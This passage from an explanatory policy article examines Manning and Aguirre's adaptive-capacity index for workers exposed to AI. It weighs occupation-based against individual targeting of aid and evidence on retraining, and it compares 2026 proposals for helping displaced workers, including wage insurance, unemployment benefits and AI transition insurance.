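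| AI and human skills become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| Perfect substitutes, and exposure rises ninefold | 14.8% | 62.0% |

Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% in every case where AI and human skills remain complements. It reaches 14.8% when they become perfect substitutes and exposure also rises, even though most unemployed people in that scenario retrain.

The estimate of 0.484 relies on wages at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. After adoption, wages grew 2 to 3 percentage points faster for the most exposed tenth of workers than for their colleagues. But at firms that cut jobs, exposed workers did significantly worse than their colleagues. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may not capture the effects of newer models. They also assume that AI must learn from data that workers generate, an assumption that is less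 convincing now that developers also train models by trial and error.

The retraining assumption is just as important. The researchers set the costs and benefits of retraining to match studies of past programs, in which about 15% of workers retrained and earned about 9% more. If exposure rises ninefold, the retraining rate in the model has to reach almost 69%. Past programs don't show whether colleges could teach that many people, or whether employers would value the new skills as much if so many workers had them.

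The model does not include savings or age, two of the index's four measures. In this version, everyone lives from paycheck to paycheck, and workers leave the labor force at a constant rate, so someone with 40 years of experience expects to keep working for as long as someone who has just started. In reality, a 60-year-old secretary has much less time than a new worker to earn back the cost of a retraining course. The model therefore can't show whether people in low-scoring occupations would retrain as readily as it assumes.

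## Using the score to decide who gets help

In the Brookings summary, Manning and colleagues suggest that officials focus funding for displaced workers on those with the weakest adaptive capacity. The idea goes back to *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025), a policy brief that Manning sent the federal government ten months earlier, while it was preparing the US AI Action Plan. The brief's map of vulnerable workers came from an early version of the study.

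In the brief, Manning asks the government to monitor the occupations most vulnerable to AI by collecting data on AI adoption, hiring and job separations. Researchers could then check whether early predictions about these occupations were right. He also asks the Department of Labor to explore "automation adjustment assistance" for affected workers in high-risk occupations. The program could expand if data on automation and job changes showed a need.

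Manning would model the new program partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. TAA offered extended unemployment benefits, wage supplements and help finding a job, according to OnLabor, a labor law blog. Congress let it expire in June 2022, and only workers whose petitions were already approved still receive benefits. Manning's brief doesn't propose a benefit level or a budget for the new program.

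The index is better suited to monitoring than to deciding who is eligible for help, because mistakes in monitoring do little harm. If a watch list wrongly includes general office clerks, the government collects some data it didn't need, whereas laid-off receptionists would go without help if they were wrongly left off an eligibility list.

Manning wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish quarterly data on workers' moves between occupations, instead of only between industries. Researchers could use these data to improve the index by testing its skill transferability measure against the moves people actually make.

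### How accurate would targeting by occupation be?

A program open only to workers in the ten vulnerable occupations would exclude a web designer with no savings and accept a secretary with plenty of savings and two job offers. The more people in the same occupation differ, the more often this would happen.

Suppose researchers could give every worker an individual adaptive capacity score, and the scores followed a bell curve. If these scores had a correlation of 0.5 with occupations' scores, occupation would account for a quarter of the variation in individual scores. The table shows what would happen if a program tried to reach every highly exposed worker whose individual score is in the bottom quarter by covering the 6.1 million workers in vulnerable occupations.

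| Correlation between individual and occupational scores | Low-scoring people reached | Low-scoring people missed | Other people included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.3 million | 5.8 million | 3.8 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 4.4 million | 3.2 million |
| 0.7 | 3.7 million | 2.9 million | 2.4 million |

With a correlation of 0.5, the program would miss more of its intended recipients than it reached. It would still do much better than picking 6.1 million highly exposed workers at random, which would include only about 1.2 million low-scoring people.

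Manning and Aguirre don't estimate the real correlation. It may well be modest, because savings and age vary widely among people with the same job title. The table also makes the index look slightly better than it is, because it is based on the assumption that the 6.1 million workers are typical of the bottom quarter for adaptability, when most are near the top of that quarter.

### Targeting people instead

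The government already targets individuals in its main job training program. One part gives priority to people who have low incomes, receive public benefits or face other barriers to work. Another serves people who have lost their jobs or received notice of a layoff.

A savings test would identify the web designer with no savings, but it would require more paperwork and give less to someone who had saved in case they lost their job. Age is easier to verify, and older displaced workers are much less likely than younger ones to find new work. But a minimum age would exclude a 40-year-old single parent with no savings.

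Actual job loss is the simplest test, because nobody has to predict whom AI will displace. It can also be cheaper than paying everyone in a vulnerable occupation. About 7.4 million workers were displaced for all reasons between 2023 and 2025, or 2.5 million a year, so giving each of them $1,000 would cost about $2.5 billion a year. Giving $1,000 to everyone in a vulnerable occupation would cost $6.1 billion.

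Limiting the payment to people who lost a job in a vulnerable occupation would cut the cost to about $0.1 billion, if those workers lose jobs at the average rate. But this would exclude about 96% of displaced workers, including many with few savings.

Help based on occupation can start before a layoff, so a payroll clerk could take an evening course while she still has a salary. A reasonable compromise would be to use the index for outreach, such as telling clerical workers about courses and local openings, and to base cash payments on job loss and personal circumstances. A secretary who didn't need the information could ignore it.

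The index could also guide how funding is divided between places, but only roughly. Suppose a fund paid each area $1,000 for every worker in a vulnerable occupation. Averaged over all local workers, 90% of areas would get between $31 and $52 per worker. Areas at the top of that range would get about two thirds more than those at the bottom, based only on their mix of jobs, with no information about local savings.

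### Different weaknesses call for different help

A low score doesn't tell an agency what to offer. Each of the four measures points to a different kind of help:

| Weakness | Help that addresses it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low savings | Unemployment benefits or other cash during the job search | Some people don't qualify for benefits |
| Narrow skills | Retraining | The new occupation may also be shrinking |
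| Older age | Wage insurance or short courses | Few working years left to recover the cost of long training |
| Few local jobs | Moving grants or remote work | People may have family or a home they can't leave |

To get unemployment benefits, workers must have earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months, and must be actively looking for work, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. States have some freedom to set how much they pay and for how long. A secretary who has worked steadily for years would probably qualify, but a graduate who never found a first job would not.

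Wage insurance, as Brookings (2016) describes it, is a government payment that tops up the earnings of laid-off workers whose new jobs pay less. If it covered half the loss, a secretary who went from $900 a week to $700 would get an extra $100. This would suit an older worker whose experience is worth less to a new employer. But it pays nothing until she finds a job, so it wouldn't help with rent while she searches.

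Remote work could give a clerk in Laramie access to employers across the country, but she would have to compete with other clerks nationwide for those jobs. AI agents can also attempt much of the work that people do entirely on a computer.

### How AI-exposed workers fared in job training

The index ranks workers by how badly losing their job would probably affect them, which may differ from how much they would gain from help. The most relevant evidence on training comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It uses records from the federal training program, which pays for courses ranging from nursing degrees to data analysis.

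The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had received only job search assistance. Both had left their programs in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations ranked by AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics.

The records cover about 1.67 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, but only 22% have complete occupation codes. After dropping records with other gaps, the researchers had 108,215 matched cases. Many of the most exposed trainees had been office clerks, customer service representatives or cashiers, so the sample includes people much like those in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group.

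Hyman and colleagues split occupations at the median for exposure, mainly using a 2018 measure of how suitable tasks are for machine learning. In the three quarters after training, people from the more exposed half earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches (about 14%, in 2010 dollars). People from the less exposed half gained more, roughly $1,960 per quarter.

Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from the more exposed half. Hyman and colleagues conclude that exposed workers mostly adjust by avoiding AI-intensive work, and that training helps them do so. Still, in 25% to 40% of occupations, workers on average moved into work that was both better paid and more AI-intensive. Legal workers, of whom paralegals were the largest group, ranked highest on an index of such moves.

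These are large gains for a public training program, and there are some reasons to trust them. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand. The main results cover only people with earnings in all six quarters studied, but including the others barely changed the estimates.

The biggest weakness is that training wasn't assigned at random. Caseworkers decide who gets it, which the researchers think makes selection somewhat closer to random. But caseworkers may choose people who seem motivated or likely to succeed, and the records wouldn't show those differences between two equally experienced clerks.

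It is also unclear whether the gains would be as large now. They came mostly from the most recent years studied, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate is a more useful signal when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. If so, retraining may help less now that employers are hiring fewer people into exposed occupations. However, an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programs work better in weak labor markets.

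The researchers followed earnings for only three quarters after training, which is too short to show whether the gains make up for the pay lost while training. Trainees stayed in their programs one to two quarters longer than their matches. Suppose a clerk who could have earned $11,000 a quarter gives up two quarters of pay to train. If training then raises her earnings by $1,470 a quarter, she would need about 15 quarters, or nearly four years, to make up the $22,000. That might be fine if she is 40, but it is risky if she is 62. Some trainees work while they study, which would shorten the time needed to recover the lost pay.

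The main results are broken down by exposure rather than adaptive capacity, so they don't show whether people from low-scoring occupations gain more or less from training than others. If these workers gain less, they may need more cash or wage insurance instead.

### Who would qualify under the main proposals

In 2026, policy groups published many plans for helping displaced workers. The plans differ most clearly in whether workers have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI.

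Some proposals would tie help to job losses caused by AI or automation. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* proposes "AI transition insurance", a form of unemployment insurance for job losses directly related to automation. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, with an income guarantee if AI causes lasting mass joblessness.

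This approach directs money to the harm that politicians have promised to address, and it could justify asking companies that profit from AI to pay. But it is hard to prove that AI caused a layoff. If a firm installs payroll software during a bad year for sales and then lets a clerk go, the firm could blame either the software or the sales. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) points out that even researchers who track AI's effects on jobs rely on indirect signs.

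A list of occupations could make this easier, because the government could presume that AI was a factor when someone on the list lost a job. But the government should base that list on exposure or, better, on evidence of job losses, rather than on adaptive capacity, which indicates how much help people might need but not why they lost their jobs.

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June that would base some support on workers' exposure to AI. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the framework's main proposal while unemployment stays near 5% is to give everyone a capital account with a stake in AI companies. Children, young adults and "exposed workers" could withdraw money during career transitions. The framework also proposes wage insurance and training grants. If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would put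 more weight on longer and more uniform unemployment insurance.

Manning and Aguirre's results show that if eligibility depended only on being in the top quarter for exposure, most of the people who could withdraw money would be in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Considering adaptive capacity as well would direct more of the money to clerical workers. A savings test would probably target the money more accurately, since savings are the main reason exposed workers score well on adaptive capacity.

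Other proposals would help people regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for workers who lose a job "for any reason". Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a national minimum unemployment benefit, wider eligibility and automatic increases in support when layoffs rise. It also proposes federal wage insurance, aimed mainly at mid- and late-career workers.

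The case for broad insurance is that nobody knows whom AI will displace. Exposure rankings have changed considerably since 2023, and employment of medical secretaries is growing despite their high exposure. Unemployment insurance would cover a medical secretary or a warehouse worker without anyone predicting which of them would be laid off. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who modeled several long-term scenarios for AI and the federal budget, argue that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable. Broad insurance seems to do that better than aid limited to a list of ten occupations.

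The case for targeting is that broad programs spread money thinly and may offer little that is specific to clerical workers. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that because AI's effects will be uneven, policies should be targeted and adaptable rather than sweeping. That is a good reason to offer different services to different people, but a weaker reason to fix eligibility in advance, because a list of eligible occupations is slow to change.

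Two other proposals focus on preparing now. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* adds details and cost estimates to his plan to protect workers from disruption by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about how fast and how widely AI will displace workers doesn't justify delay.

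Some people object to new programs altogether. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Chetty's finding that higher benefits lengthen job searches partly supports this concern, though he considered much of the delay a good thing.

The history of trade assistance suggests that how help is delivered may matter as much as who is eligible. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* concludes from that history that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to connect more workers with unions. That might suit clerical workers who want a say in how their employers use AI, as well as help after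 a layoff.

### Is anyone using the index?

The June framework from Brookings surveys what governments were doing by mid-2026. It sorts policies into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" that reduce harm and "shifts" that change the role of paid work. It lists options without setting a single eligibility rule or budget. It mentions adaptive capacity in passing but doesn't link any state or federal measure to Manning and Aguirre's index.

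Most of the measures it describes wouldn't need such an index. Illinois has banned using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require disclosure of AI-related layoffs. New Jersey lawmakers have introduced bills on a right to retraining, and New York has set up a commission to recommend ways to protect workers' economic security.

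The disclosure bill is closest to Manning's call for better monitoring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories could also help, but they leave out how well workers could cope with losing a job.
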